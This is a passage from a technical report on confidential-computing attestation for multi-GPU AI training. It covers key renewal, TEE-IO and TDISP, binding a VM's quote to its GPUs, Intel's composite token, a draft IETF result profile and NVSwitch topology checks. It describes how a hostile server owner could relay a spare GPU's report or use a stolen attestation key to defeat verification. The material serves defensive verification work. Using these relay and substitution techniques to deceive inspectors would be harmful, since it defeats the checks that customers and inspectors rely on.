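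The remedy is to replace the key before the counter runs out, which NVIDIA's software can do automatically in some modes. The first general release for the H100 could not do this, according to NVIDIA's release notes. As of August 2025, the feature was still missing on Blackwell and in Protected PCIe, the mode the example job uses. In Protected PCIe, transfers fail when the counter runs out, and getting new keys requires shutting down and relaunching the VM.

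NVIDIA also warns that an attacker who records a very large amount of ciphertext under one key has a slightly better chance of breaking it, and leaves each user to set the limit. For a training run of several months, the operator should therefore schedule VM restarts to coincide with checkpoints, the saved copies from which training can resume. Each restart requires attesting the VM and its eight GPUs again.

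Bounce buffers can also run out of space. Alibaba Cloud sets the shared region to 6 per cent of a VM's memory by default, up to 1 GiB, and network cards and disks use the same region. On a confidential VM with eight GPUs, several extra network interfaces or data disks can fill it and prevent the VM from starting. The error is a failed memory allocation, which an operator could easily mistake for a GPU fault.

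### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor and examined the shared memory from the host's side. They found that the commands were encrypted but the headers and queue pointers around them were not, so a host could see when the driver issued commands. A host could also change the pointers, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

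A host could also estimate the size of transfers through the GPU System Processor by timing them. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The signal that the driver has finished wiping freed GPU memory is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it.

None of these experiments recovered a model or any training data. The larger uncertainty is about CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, which moves the weights and training data. Its relevant parts are closed source, so Gu and colleagues could watch it fetch its keys and call encryption functions but could not confirm that it encrypts everything it should. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested one GPU per VM with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and later drivers may behave differently.

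### TEE-IO and the four TDISP states

TEE-IO relies mainly on two standards. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in the hardware at each end of the connection. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a VM establishes trust in a device and when that trust ends.

Both need a trusted party on the processor's side, because the host still controls the server's PCIe configuration. This party, known in the standards as the TEE security manager, is the TDX module on Intel and the Secure Processor on AMD. The manager opens an SPDM session with a matching component in the device, sets up the IDE keys and passes the VM's decisions to the device. An interface on the device is always in one of four states.

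1. *Unlocked.* The host can configure the device as it likes. The device has no access to any VM's private memory.

2. *Locked.* The security manager asks the device to freeze its configuration, and the device returns a nonce. Any later change to a protected setting causes an error. The VM now examines the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and an interface report, which describes the memory ranges and functions that the device offers. It can make the decision itself or send the evidence to a remote verifier.

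3. *Running.* If the VM accepts the device, the security manager sends a start request containing the nonce. The nonce ties the VM's acceptance to the configuration it examined. A host that unlocked the device, changed it and locked it again would cause a new nonce, and the start request would fail. Once the device is running, the processor lets it read and write the VM's private memory.

4. *Error.* A forbidden change or a broken encrypted connection leads here. The device must stop and must not release the VM's data. Before the VM can use it again, the device has to return to the unlocked state and go through every check once more.

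While the device runs, packets on the trusted connection carry a marker called the T-bit. The processor's memory-management hardware controls access using the T-bit and its own record of which device belongs to which VM, called the Secure Device Table on AMD. A different device on the same server cannot gain access merely by sending packets, because it lacks the IDE keys and the record does not list it.

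IDE protects the contents of each packet and detects changes to the header, but the standard does not require devices to encrypt the header. Someone probing the connection can still learn memory addresses and the size and timing of transfers. TEE-IO does remove the queues and pointers in shared memory that Gu and colleagues could read with host software alone. It also removes the risk that a developer using bounce buffers will forget to encrypt some type of data, because IDE covers all traffic on the connection.

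### What a verifier can learn about the link

With bounce buffers, a verifier has no direct evidence about the link and has to infer its security from other facts. The VM's measurements show that it runs an unmodified NVIDIA driver. The GPU's report shows that it is in confidential mode, which blocks the host from its protected memory. If both hold, the driver should be sending encrypted data, because the GPU has no other route for it. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the driver being the one that the VM measured, so it fails if the driver sits on a writable disk.

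With TEE-IO, the VM has direct evidence about the link. It can read the interface report and get confirmation from the security manager that the device is running over an encrypted connection. A remote verifier receives this evidence only if the VM forwards it. NVIDIA's version 3.0 token has no claim for the method of link protection, and an Intel quote has no field listing attached devices. A GPU could therefore pass every check in the token regardless of which method is in use.

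A verifier that wants proof of TEE-IO should therefore ask for four things:

- the device's certificates and measurements, with a fresh nonce
- the TDISP interface report
- the security manager's statement that the interface is running and its IDE connection is active
- VM measurements showing software that refuses the device in any other state.

The VM can put a hash of the first three into the report data of its own quote. The processor's signature then covers them, and the verifier can check that nobody replaced them in transit. Support for TEE-IO in the processor and GPU doesn't show that the link is using it, since the driver may still be using bounce buffers.

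Each vendor currently packages this evidence differently. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes a profile of the Entity Attestation Token, a standard token format, for devices assigned to confidential VMs, so that verifiers outside the VM could read evidence about any vendor's device in the same way. They would still need separate proof of binding, meaning that the device described in the evidence is attached to this particular VM.

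### How far TEE-IO has come

Intel published its specification, TDX Connect, and AMD published SEV-TIO in 2023, but working systems have taken longer because every part of the path must support TEE-IO. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU, and suitable firmware and drivers as requirements. Any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU must also pass IDE traffic through. Hopper GPUs support only bounce buffers, so the example job cannot use TEE-IO.

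NVIDIA's statements about TEE-IO on Blackwell have been inconsistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper describes it as an available alternative in one place and a future one in another. The release notes from the same month, August 2025, list bounce buffers for every supported mode. Gu and colleagues found that, according to the notes for the later driver 590, Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers.

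Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, starting with AMD processors. That version can set up the encrypted connection, but the steps in which a confidential VM accepts the device and gives it access to private memory were left for later releases.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, for its confidential container design, lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors. Both predate the generation that introduced SEV-TIO, so GPUs in those servers must use bounce buffers. Newer processors may well have SEV-TIO hardware already, and drivers after 590 may use it, but a buyer should ask for the evidence described above before accepting a server as a TEE-IO system.

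### What the encryption costs

NVIDIA's recent measurements cover inference, which means running a finished model. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reported tests of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight language model, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX. The tests compared throughput with confidential mode on and off, measured in tokens (words or parts of words) per second per GPU. The model used 8-bit numbers, and each request produced 1,024 tokens.

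| Requests at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token input | Throughput lost, 8,192-token input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss was about 4.9 per cent with short inputs and 2.8 per cent with long ones. NVIDIA claims 98 per cent of normal performance in its summary, but only two of the fourteen settings reached that. The loss is still small. The time per output token, which determines how fast the user sees text appear, rose by at most 8.1 per cent. NVIDIA also measured the time to the first token, which slow transfers of the input should affect most, but left those results out of its table.

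Most of the loss probably comes from starting work on the GPU rather than from moving data. Launching each small program requires encrypted commands, which add a fixed delay that matters less when the program runs for longer. That would fit the lower losses with long inputs. NVIDIA and others had also changed the inference software to suit confidential mode, which can prevent copying from overlapping with computation as it normally does. One change kept the copying of finished tokens from holding up the scheduler. Operators with older software will probably see larger losses.

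NVIDIA does not say which link method the test used. The host ran Linux 6.17, two versions before the first general support for link encryption, so the test probably used bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that TEE-IO performs better because it removes the extra copies, but they give no measurements. NVIDIA's figures do not include a fair comparison, which would run the same model on the same GPUs with each method.

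The figures also do not carry over to training on 1,152 GPUs, where servers must exchange results. Unlike loading a batch of text, these exchanges are not small compared with the computing. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with these confidential modes, so data bound for another server must pass through the bounce buffer on the way out and through another on arrival. The CPUs do the VM's share of the encryption for these transfers, so the choice of encryption library affects speed. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or newer of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, because it uses faster processor instructions.

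### Other accelerators and servers without a confidential VM

Memory protection differs between NVIDIA GPUs. The RTX PRO 6000 keeps its memory in chips outside the GPU package and encrypts the traffic to them. Hopper GPUs keep their memory inside the package and store data there unencrypted. A policy should therefore check the hardware model in the token as well as the result.

A verifier cannot simply reuse NVIDIA's rules for AMD's GPUs or other makers' accelerators. SPDM defines how a device delivers certificates and measurements, but each maker decides what the measurements cover. To check an AMD GPU, a verifier needs AMD's root certificate, AMD's reference values and a description of each measurement. TDISP would at least standardize the locking and acceptance steps across makers. Researchers have also built confidential modes for other kinds of AI chip, and Gu and colleagues note that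 these researchers usually had more freedom to change the hardware than those working with commercial GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer arrangement without a confidential VM, called "Confidential Bare Metal". An AI company takes over a whole server in somebody else's data centre and runs its own software directly on it. The data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary, but the company's host software and administrators "remain trusted", according to NVIDIA's documentation. This suits a company protecting its model from the data centre's owner much better than it suits an inspector, because the company's administrators control the driver that collects the GPU's evidence.

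## Proving that the virtual machine and the GPUs belong together

A valid quote from the VM on one server and valid reports from eight GPUs show that a sound VM and eight sound GPUs exist, but not that the VM is using those GPUs. If the VM is sending its data to some other card, the eight reports do nothing to protect that data.

The gap exists because the host's hypervisor decides which GPU a VM receives. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models on TDX and H100 GPUs, assumes that the attacker runs the hypervisor, so it treats the connection to the GPU as untrusted by default and requires the VM to obtain an attestation token from the GPU. The VM also needs proof that the token describes the GPU it is connected to.

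### A genuine GPU that answers for another

Suppose the owner of server 17 in the example job wants to read the training data. The owner replaces one of the server's GPUs with a card that has confidential mode switched off, and keeps a genuine, correctly configured spare H100 in another room. When the verifier sends its challenge, the owner passes the nonce to the spare, which signs a fresh report. The signature is valid and every measurement matches, but the report describes the spare, not the card in the server.

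To complete this relay attack, the owner must get the spare's report into server 17's answer. This is easy if a program outside the VM collects the GPU evidence. If a program inside the VM collects it, the owner must either control that program or use a false VM.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took the second route. They used a stolen Intel attestation key to pass off an unprotected machine as a confidential VM (the theft is covered later, under physical attacks). They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as the machine's own, so they did not need to break a GPU. Two applications built on dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

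Hosts can relay evidence about VMs too. *Proof of Cloud* describes several such attacks and counters them by tying the VM's evidence to a TPM in the same chassis. *PRA-TLS* (2026) covers setups where a separate background program collects the evidence. A protected program beside the collector encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that it can derive only on that machine. The protected application then tries to decrypt the nonce with the key it derives itself. If the collector is on another machine, the two keys differ and decryption fails.

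A processor and a GPU from different makers share no built-in secret, so they can't use this method directly. They have to create a shared secret when they connect, and someone has to vouch for how they created it. The industry does not regard the problem as solved. In a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed binding separate components together to resist relay and substitution attacks among the challenges they had encountered.

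### Four ways to bind, from weakest to strongest

All four methods below assume that the processor and the GPU are genuine and that their signing keys are secret. They differ in what else must be trusted.

| Method | What it proves | What else must be honest | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same nonce in both reports | Both devices answered the same challenge | Whoever carries the nonce to the GPU | A report from a GPU in any other machine |
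| A hash of the GPU evidence in the VM's report data | Software in the VM had this evidence when it requested the quote | The program that collects the evidence | Evidence that the program fetched from elsewhere |
| A measured driver that checks the GPU and holds the SPDM session keys | Only the GPU that the driver checked can read what the driver encrypts | All privileged software in the VM | A host that forwards the encrypted traffic to a distant GPU |
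| Device assignment through TDISP | The processor has attached this locked device to this VM | The security manager, and the VM software that passes on the evidence | Attacks on the chips themselves |

The verifier sends server 17 a nonce, and the VM returns a quote with a hash of it in `tdx_report_data`. The owner relays the same nonce to the spare GPU. NVIDIA's token for the spare GPU then shows the right value in `eat_nonce`, "true" for `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` and "success" for `measres`, so none of these fields reveals the relay.

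The verifier could detect the spare from its identifier, in the ueid field, if it has a trustworthy list of the GPUs in server 17. Searching for duplicate identifiers will help only if the spare also answers for another server in the job. The token has another claim with a similar name, x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches, but NVIDIA uses it only to show that the reply about revoked certificates is fresh.

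**A hash in the report data.** Here the VM collects the GPU evidence before it requests its quote. Intel's client software can take data supplied by the user, append it to the nonce and place the SHA-512 hash of the result with the evidence:

tdx_report_data = SHA-512(nonce, user data).

A SHA-512 hash is exactly 64 bytes, which fills the user-data field. If that field contains a hash of the GPU evidence, the processor's signature covers the evidence indirectly. The owner of server 17 cannot then swap in the spare's report after the VM has requested the quote, because the verifier will recompute the hash and get a different value. But the hash doesn't prove where the evidence came from, so it will still match if the collecting program fetched the spare's report over the network before the quote was requested.

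**A measured driver.** The verifier now also compares tdx_mrtd and the runtime registers with the reference values for an approved image. The image's read-only disk contains the NVIDIA driver and the program that collects the GPU's report. The approved program requests the report from the local driver, detects that confidential mode is off on the card in server 17, and does not start the job.

The owner could try forwarding the driver's SPDM messages to the spare. The spare would then complete the key exchange, and the driver would encrypt the training data with keys that the card in the slot does not have. This protects the data only if the driver requests the report within the same session. Otherwise, the host could send the report request to one GPU and the data to another. Forwarding would probably be very slow, and it would gain the owner nothing against a customer who cares only about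 secrecy, but it would still deceive an inspector who wants to know which building a GPU is in.

This method depends on a lot of software. A program with administrator rights in the VM can request a quote with any report data, so the verifier has to approve all software with those rights, including the tenant's own code. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* follows the same logic, with the driver installed only inside the VM and the operator required to register the hash of the VM's image as a reference value before anyone releases production keys.

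Sources disagree on whether the GPU itself enforces any of this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed. But in the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the driver and GPU agree on keys before any attestation, and the VM's user can set the ready bit by hand. A verifier should therefore assume that the software in the VM, not the GPU, enforces the result of the check.

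**Device assignment through TDISP.** When TEE-IO works, the processor-side security manager binds the GPU to the VM, and its confirmation that the interface is running becomes part of the evidence. The VM has to forward this evidence to a remote verifier, so the verifier still has to check the VM's measurements.

TDISP is the strongest of the four because the binding depends on a small component that neither the host nor the tenant controls, rather than on a large body of software. The Hopper GPUs in the example job lack TDISP, so the best available combination is a measured driver and a hash of the GPU evidence placed in the report data.

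### Intel's composite token

Intel Trust Authority, the verification service introduced earlier, provides a ready-made composite flow for attesting a VM and its GPUs together.

1. Intel's client software, running in the VM, obtains a nonce from the service.

2. The client requests a TDX quote. It separately asks the NVIDIA driver for an attestation report and certificate chain from each GPU, and puts these in a field called evidence_list, with one entry per GPU.

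3. The client sends the quote and the list to the service in one request.

4. The service verifies the quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.

5. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU evidence with the reference manifests and returns its own signed token.

6. Intel's service verifies the certificate on NVIDIA's token and nests the token's contents under the heading "nvgpu". The claims about the VM go under "tdx".

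7. Intel signs the combined token, and the relying party checks it.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable at step 4, Intel returns an error and no token, even for the VM. A customer should supply an NVIDIA access key with the request, because Intel warns that NVIDIA may otherwise slow or interrupt the service. Intel can also use a locally installed verifier, which avoids the call to NVIDIA's attestation service but still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

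Intel's signature on the combined token shows that both sets of evidence passed, but not that they came from one machine. Intel says the GPU server "can be local or remote", provided that the driver runs on the same server as the GPU. Intel's Go client has a function, GPUAttester, for getting evidence from a remote GPU. There are legitimate reasons to collect evidence remotely, but the owner of server 17 needs the same capability.

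Intel's sample token identifies the server's Intel platform by the platform_instance_id in its "tdx" part and each GPU by its ueid, but no field links these identifiers. In the sample, the data that the VM attached to its quote appear under attester_runtime_data and consist of a nonce and a public key, with no hash of the GPU evidence. Intel advises against using the GPU's eat_nonce in the service's appraisal policies, so a relying party that wants even the weakest form of binding should compare the nonces itself.

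In the sample, the claim x-nvidia-overall-att-result is "true", but it covers only the GPUs. The VM's part of the same token has attester_tcb_status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A policy that checks only the overall result would accept the server despite the VM's out-of-date status.

A customer can strengthen the flow by having the VM hash the GPU evidence and include that hash in the data attached to the quote. But Intel's token does not return the original GPU evidence, and the digests it lists for each GPU cover NVIDIA's claims about that GPU. The VM must therefore send the original evidence to the relying party separately, so that the relying party can recompute the hash.

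### Nesting GPU evidence in the quote

Patidar and colleagues use this nesting in the commercial service that rents GPU servers from anonymous owners. Their VM repeats the procedure about every 72 minutes. A validator, one of many independent parties that check the servers, first sends the VM a nonce. The VM then runs NVIDIA's attestation software and combines the output with details such as the GPU specifications. It puts this payload in the user data of its TDX quote and sends the quote and details to the validator.

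The validators have no access to Intel's service, so they forward everything to the key broker. The broker has Intel verify the quote, then itself checks Intel's signature on the result, the VM's measurements, and the NVIDIA report nested in the user data. If any of these three checks fails, the broker marks the server as offline and the server receives no work.

A GPU report is too long for the quote's report data, so the processor has to sign a hash of it, with the full report sent alongside. This stops the validators or the network from replacing the GPU report. It also gives the broker one signed object to evaluate for each server.

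Patidar and colleagues put the nonce in the payload and the quote. A verifier based on this design should also require the same nonce in each GPU's own report. Otherwise, a malicious collecting program could include an old GPU report in a fresh quote.

Patidar and colleagues also tie each VM to the network address from which it first attested. If the address changes, the VM becomes permanently unusable and the owner must request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a VM's encrypted disk to another machine, but an owner can get around this by routing one machine's traffic through another's address. Where Intel's platform_instance_id is available, it would be better to tie the VM to that, because it identifies the hardware.

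For the example job, each server could calculate

report data = SHA-512(nonce, the VM's public key, hash of all the GPU reports).

The program should sort the eight reports by GPU identifier before hashing them, so that the hash does not depend on the order in which the driver lists the GPUs. It can add the reports from the four NVSwitches to the same hash. The verifier then receives 144 bundles, each covered by one processor's signature, instead of 1,872 separate pieces. It still has to check each piece, but anyone substituting a GPU report must now do so inside a VM, before that VM requests its quote.

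If every report in the bundle is valid but the hash does not match, somebody may have replaced a report in transit. A software update that changed the sorting or encoding would cause the same mismatch, but usually on every server that received the update.

### What happened on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tried to build a complete chain of this kind on servers it did not control. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Compatibility problems kept Intel's composite flow from working there at the time, so CENSUS linked the TDX and GPU attestations itself.

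A small server ran inside the VM. A client sent it a nonce, and the server generated a key pair and a certificate for TLS connections. It then requested a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the report data. The client verified the quote, compared the measurements with known values and checked that the hash matched the certificate it had received.

The client next opened a TLS connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate. It asked the server over this connection to attest the GPU. The server checked that confidential mode was on, developer mode was off and the GPU was ready, then obtained NVIDIA's token and returned it. The client evaluated the token and uploaded its workload through the same server.

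The quote in this design proves which VM holds the TLS key but contains no GPU evidence. The client accepts the GPU token because that VM delivered it. The server in the VM also generates the nonce for the GPU, so the client relies on that server for both the origin and the freshness of the GPU report. The client therefore has to trust the VM's software, including the driver.

CENSUS identifies the driver as the weak point. The GPU's report covers its fuses and firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption while the GPU still reports approved firmware. CENSUS recommends covering the driver in the VM's attestation, for example through dm-verity. In its tests, a script installed the drivers when the VM first started, so the launch measurement alone would not have covered them.

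The testers reproduced only some of the VM's measurements. They predicted RTMR1 exactly but did not predict RTMR0, which they considered harder because its value varies more. Google's tool let them reproduce MRTD, but Google had not published the firmware's source code, so they could confirm which firmware was running but not examine it. They rebuilt one version of Intel's quoting enclave and obtained the expected hash. They found no way to do the same for the TDX module, so they had to take MRSEAM on trust.

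They also found a bug in Intel's service, which they reported and describe as non-malicious. They recommend that clients compare the fields in Intel's token with the original quote instead of relying on the verdict alone. They also note that Intel can derive a platform's private certification key, the PCK, which would let it sign a false quote. They think this is unlikely. The risk matters little to most cloud customers, but it would probably matter more to a state that does not trust the United States.

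Later research at TU Dresden has raised doubts about tying attestation to TLS. It found relay and diversion attacks on several protocols that do this, as described in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026). Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative that attests the VM first and then supplies its secrets, but the flaw has an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33697. Anyone who copies the CENSUS design should first check it against the Dresden attacks.

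### The draft result profile of July 2026

Kostal and colleagues propose a result format in which the verifier reports how it binds a VM to its GPUs, so that a relying party doesn't have to work this out for itself. Their draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it has no official standing as a standard.

The token has a section for the TDX evidence, another for the VM's operating system and one for each GPU. Each section has its own status. The binding field mentioned earlier, ear_all_submods_bound, is above these sections. It is "true" if all the components in the token are "provably bound to each other", "false" if they are not, and "unknown" if the verifier cannot determine which.

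The token can also carry a temporary public key from the VM. The relying party encrypts its secret with this key, and the VM decrypts the secret and uses it with the GPUs. The rule for releasing secrets is all-or-nothing because the relying party cannot control which of the attached GPUs receives the secret once the VM has it. The verifier must therefore establish before release that every component is both trusted and bound. A relying party that follows the rule should treat "unknown" as "false", and should do the same when the claim is missing, since the draft allows the claim to be omitted.

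The draft does not specify how a verifier should arrive at "true". One verifier might require TDISP and another might accept matching nonces, and their tokens would look alike. The optional claim ear_appraisal_policy_ids can help by identifying the policies that the verifier applied. A relying party could then require a published policy that names the binding method.

Another claim, ear_nvidia_purpose, gives the context in which the GPU was attested. The draft mentions "CC-TDISP", and its sample token has "CC-Bounce-Buffer". NVIDIA's version 3.0 token lacks this information. The claim also prevents a relying party from treating a report made for routine fleet management as one made to a confidential VM.

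The sample token illustrates the format and should not be read as a record of a real check. Its ear_all_submods_bound field is set to "true", but no other field shows why. The GPU's nonce differs from the one at the top of the token, and the TDX section has no nonce field. The GPU's model field decodes to "GH100", a Hopper chip, while the list of matching measurements refers to "GB100", a Blackwell chip. The TDX section is marked "affirming", the approving status, although Intel's status for the same platform is "OutOfDate".

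The draft makes two assumptions that limit what "true" can mean. The first is that the components never change after the operator has set up the VM. An issued token doesn't reflect later changes, so how long it stays valid matters. Intel's sample composite token is valid for five minutes, but the draft's sample is valid for eight hours. If a technician replaces a failed GPU in the first hour, the old token will still look valid for at least seven more hours.

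The other assumption, that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, rules out most large models as well as the example job. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model in NVIDIA's July 2026 tests, needs about 397 GB for its weights at 8 bits each, so holding them takes at least five H100s. Each GPU computes part of the answer and passes intermediate results to the others. Those results derive from the user's text and the model's weights, and are just as confidential.

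A model could meet the assumption if it fitted on one GPU and each GPU in the server ran its own copy. At 8 bits per weight, an H100 can hold fewer than 80 billion weights, and in practice fewer still, since it also needs memory for the requests it is processing. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, which limits an H100 to roughly 5 billion weights. Even then, GPUs that train copies of one model have to exchange updates to keep the copies the same.

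Sending this data through the VM would avoid NVLink, but every exchange would have to pass through encrypted bounce buffers, which would be far too slow for most large jobs. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink is a better solution, but the draft has no claim that a verifier could use to report it.

In an eight-GPU server, the draft's "true" can therefore cover the eight connections between the VM and its GPUs. The server also has 28 pairs of GPUs that may exchange data. On Hopper, this data passes unencrypted through four NVSwitches, and the draft has no section for a switch. For any job that splits a model across GPUs, the verifier needs separate evidence about the switches and which GPUs they connect.

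## Checking GPUs joined by NVLink, in one server or one rack

How a verifier gets evidence about the switches depends on the hardware generation. On a Hopper server, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted, a tool in the confidential VM attests the four NVSwitches. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one VM. NVIDIA has also announced attestation for a whole rack of 72 GPUs, with little explanation of how it works.

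### Why Protected PCIe trusts NVLink

In Hopper's ordinary confidential mode, NVLink and the switches are outside the trusted computing base, so the copy engines must encrypt data before one GPU sends it to another and decrypt it on arrival. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* warns that this adds latency and may slow some workloads. Protected PCIe removes the encryption and decryption steps by trusting NVLink to carry unencrypted data.

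NVIDIA does not support mixing Protected PCIe and ordinary confidential mode in the same server. In ordinary confidential mode, each GPU can be assigned to its own VM. Protected PCIe uses a single VM, which makes the switches easier to trust because no other customer's GPUs use them.

The two modes have separate settings, which can mislead an operator. In *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes preparing a server with "ppcie" on and "cc" off. A script that reads only the "cc" setting would report that server as unprotected.

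### The verification tool, stage by stage

NVIDIA's PPCIE Verifier runs inside the VM and checks all twelve devices. It needs administrator rights, the GPU and switch drivers, and Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches. NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists sixteen steps, which fall into six stages.

1. *Count the devices.* The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* finds eight GPUs and four switches. A lower count does not always mean tampering. With version 1.6.0 of the Hopper server firmware, a GPU or switch was more likely to drop off the PCIe bus during a power cycle, according to NVIDIA. Rebooting brings the device back, and version 1.7.0 fixed the fault.

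2. *Run the pre-checks.* The tool checks that each GPU and then each switch has the right configuration. It has not yet collected any signed evidence, so this stage mainly catches mistakes early.

3. *Attest the GPUs.* The tool collects a report from each GPU. A local verifier or NVIDIA's remote service judges the reports, and the tool then tests the results against a policy.

4. *Attest the switches.* This stage starts only if the GPUs passed. A switch's evidence is much like a GPU's, with a signed report, a certificate chain and a nonce. The verifier needs only one manifest for a switch, not two as for a GPU.

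5. *Check the topology.* If the switches passed, the tool checks that the devices are connected in the expected way.

6. *Set the ready state.* The tool works out the overall result, sets the ready bit on the GPUs and prints a table with the status of each check.

If a GPU fails, the tool therefore does not check the switches. An operator who replaces the GPU and runs the tool again may find a switch fault that was already there during the first run.

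The printed table is useful to someone logged in to the VM, but it is unsigned text and proves nothing to a remote party. A remote verifier needs the devices' evidence, covered by a hash in the VM's quote, and must supply the nonce itself. In the sample run, the older version 1 of the tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches inside the VM, so a remote verifier cannot confirm that they were fresh.

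Version 2 lets the user supply the nonce, as NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* explains. It also accepts evidence from stored files and a user-written policy file. Both options help with testing, but a dishonest owner could easily load evidence from another server or write a policy that accepts anything. An approved VM image should therefore prevent changes to the tool's options as well as its code.

### What the topology check compares

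NVIDIA's description of the topology check omits the rule it applies. The check probably uses three optional fields in the attestation results. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* defines `x-nvidia-switch-pdi`, which identifies the switch, and `x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis`, which lists the switch's connections to GPUs. NVIDIA says the GPU's results have a matching list of connections to switches, `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis`.

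If these fields work as their names suggest, a verifier can make three comparisons on a Hopper server:

- all eight GPUs list the same four switches
- those four match the identifiers that the switches give for themselves
- all four switches list the same eight GPUs.

A ninth GPU connected to the switches would also show up in the last comparison, as an extra entry. Each server has 8 × 4 = 32 GPU–switch pairs to check, so the example job has 4,608.

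Suppose server 17 has switches A, B, C and D, and something is wrong with D. The table is a constructed example that assumes the fields work as described.

| What happened to D | Devices counted | Switch attestation | What the link fields show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 GPUs, 4 switches | Passes | Every GPU lists A, B, C and D |
| A technician removed it | 8 GPUs, 3 switches | Passes for three | Every GPU lists A, B and C |
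| The host hid it from the VM, but it still carries traffic | 8 GPUs, 3 switches | Passes for three | The GPUs list D, which has sent no report |
| The host answers for it with switch E from another server | 8 GPUs, 4 switches | Passes | The GPUs list D, and no GPU lists E |
| A device that imitates a switch replaced it | 8 GPUs, 4 switches | Fails, for lack of a valid NVIDIA certificate | The tool does not get this far |

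Switch E shows why the exact rule matters. It is a genuine switch with approved firmware, and it signs the right nonce, so a check that only counted devices would accept it. Comparing identifiers would expose it in two ways, since no GPU in server 17 lists E, and E lists the GPUs of its own server.

NVIDIA publishes the tool's source code, so an operator or inspector can read the rule, and should do so for the version in the approved image. A remote verifier that works from tokens can make the comparisons itself. It should request version 3.0 of the claims, because version 2.0 has none of these fields, and reject any token that omits these fields.

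Even then, some uncertainty remains because NVIDIA's definitions do not explain how a GPU gets the identifier of the switch at the other end of a link. If the switch simply sends it, a modified device placed in front of a genuine switch might pass on that switch's identifier.

### What plain NVLink traffic exposes

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise the data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but gave three reasons for accepting the risk. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker would probably struggle to obtain an analyser that can decode it. The attacker would also probably have to modify the circuit board to insert one. The modification might disturb the signal enough to slow the server or corrupt data, which the user could notice. The reply described Protected PCIe mode as an explicit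 trade-off between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

These reasons are fairly good for a customer who rents from a large cloud provider, but much weaker when the owner is the suspect. A state that owns the servers has time to modify boards and could pay for an analyser. The third reason holds only if the person who notices the disturbance would report it, and in an inspection that person may work for the owner.

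Unencrypted NVLink traffic is at risk of tampering as well as eavesdropping, because it lacks the tag that exposes any change to a PCIe transfer. A device on the wire might therefore alter results without appearing in any attestation report. For an inspector, tampering may matter more than secrecy, since the owner already knows its own data.

### The limits of the mode

In August 2025, NVIDIA limited Protected PCIe to air-cooled servers. The mode needs all eight GPUs, so a server with one failed GPU cannot continue with seven. The operator of the example job therefore needs whole spare servers that have already passed attestation or can pass it quickly.

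The mode also restricts software. GPUs can exchange data over NVLink but not directly over PCIe, and they must use NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Programs can't use CUDA to share GPU memory between processes, and NVIDIA's profiling tools don't work. NCCL version 2.26.2 could slow applications by up to 10 per cent, so an operator who sees a loss of that size can check the version before attributing it to encryption.

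Each time the operator relaunches the VM to renew its PCIe keys, the tool has to recheck the GPUs and the four switches. These limits date from driver 580, and later drivers may have removed some of them.

### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. The hardware can encrypt and decrypt at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in a third forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* That removes the reason NVLink traffic was left unencrypted on Hopper.

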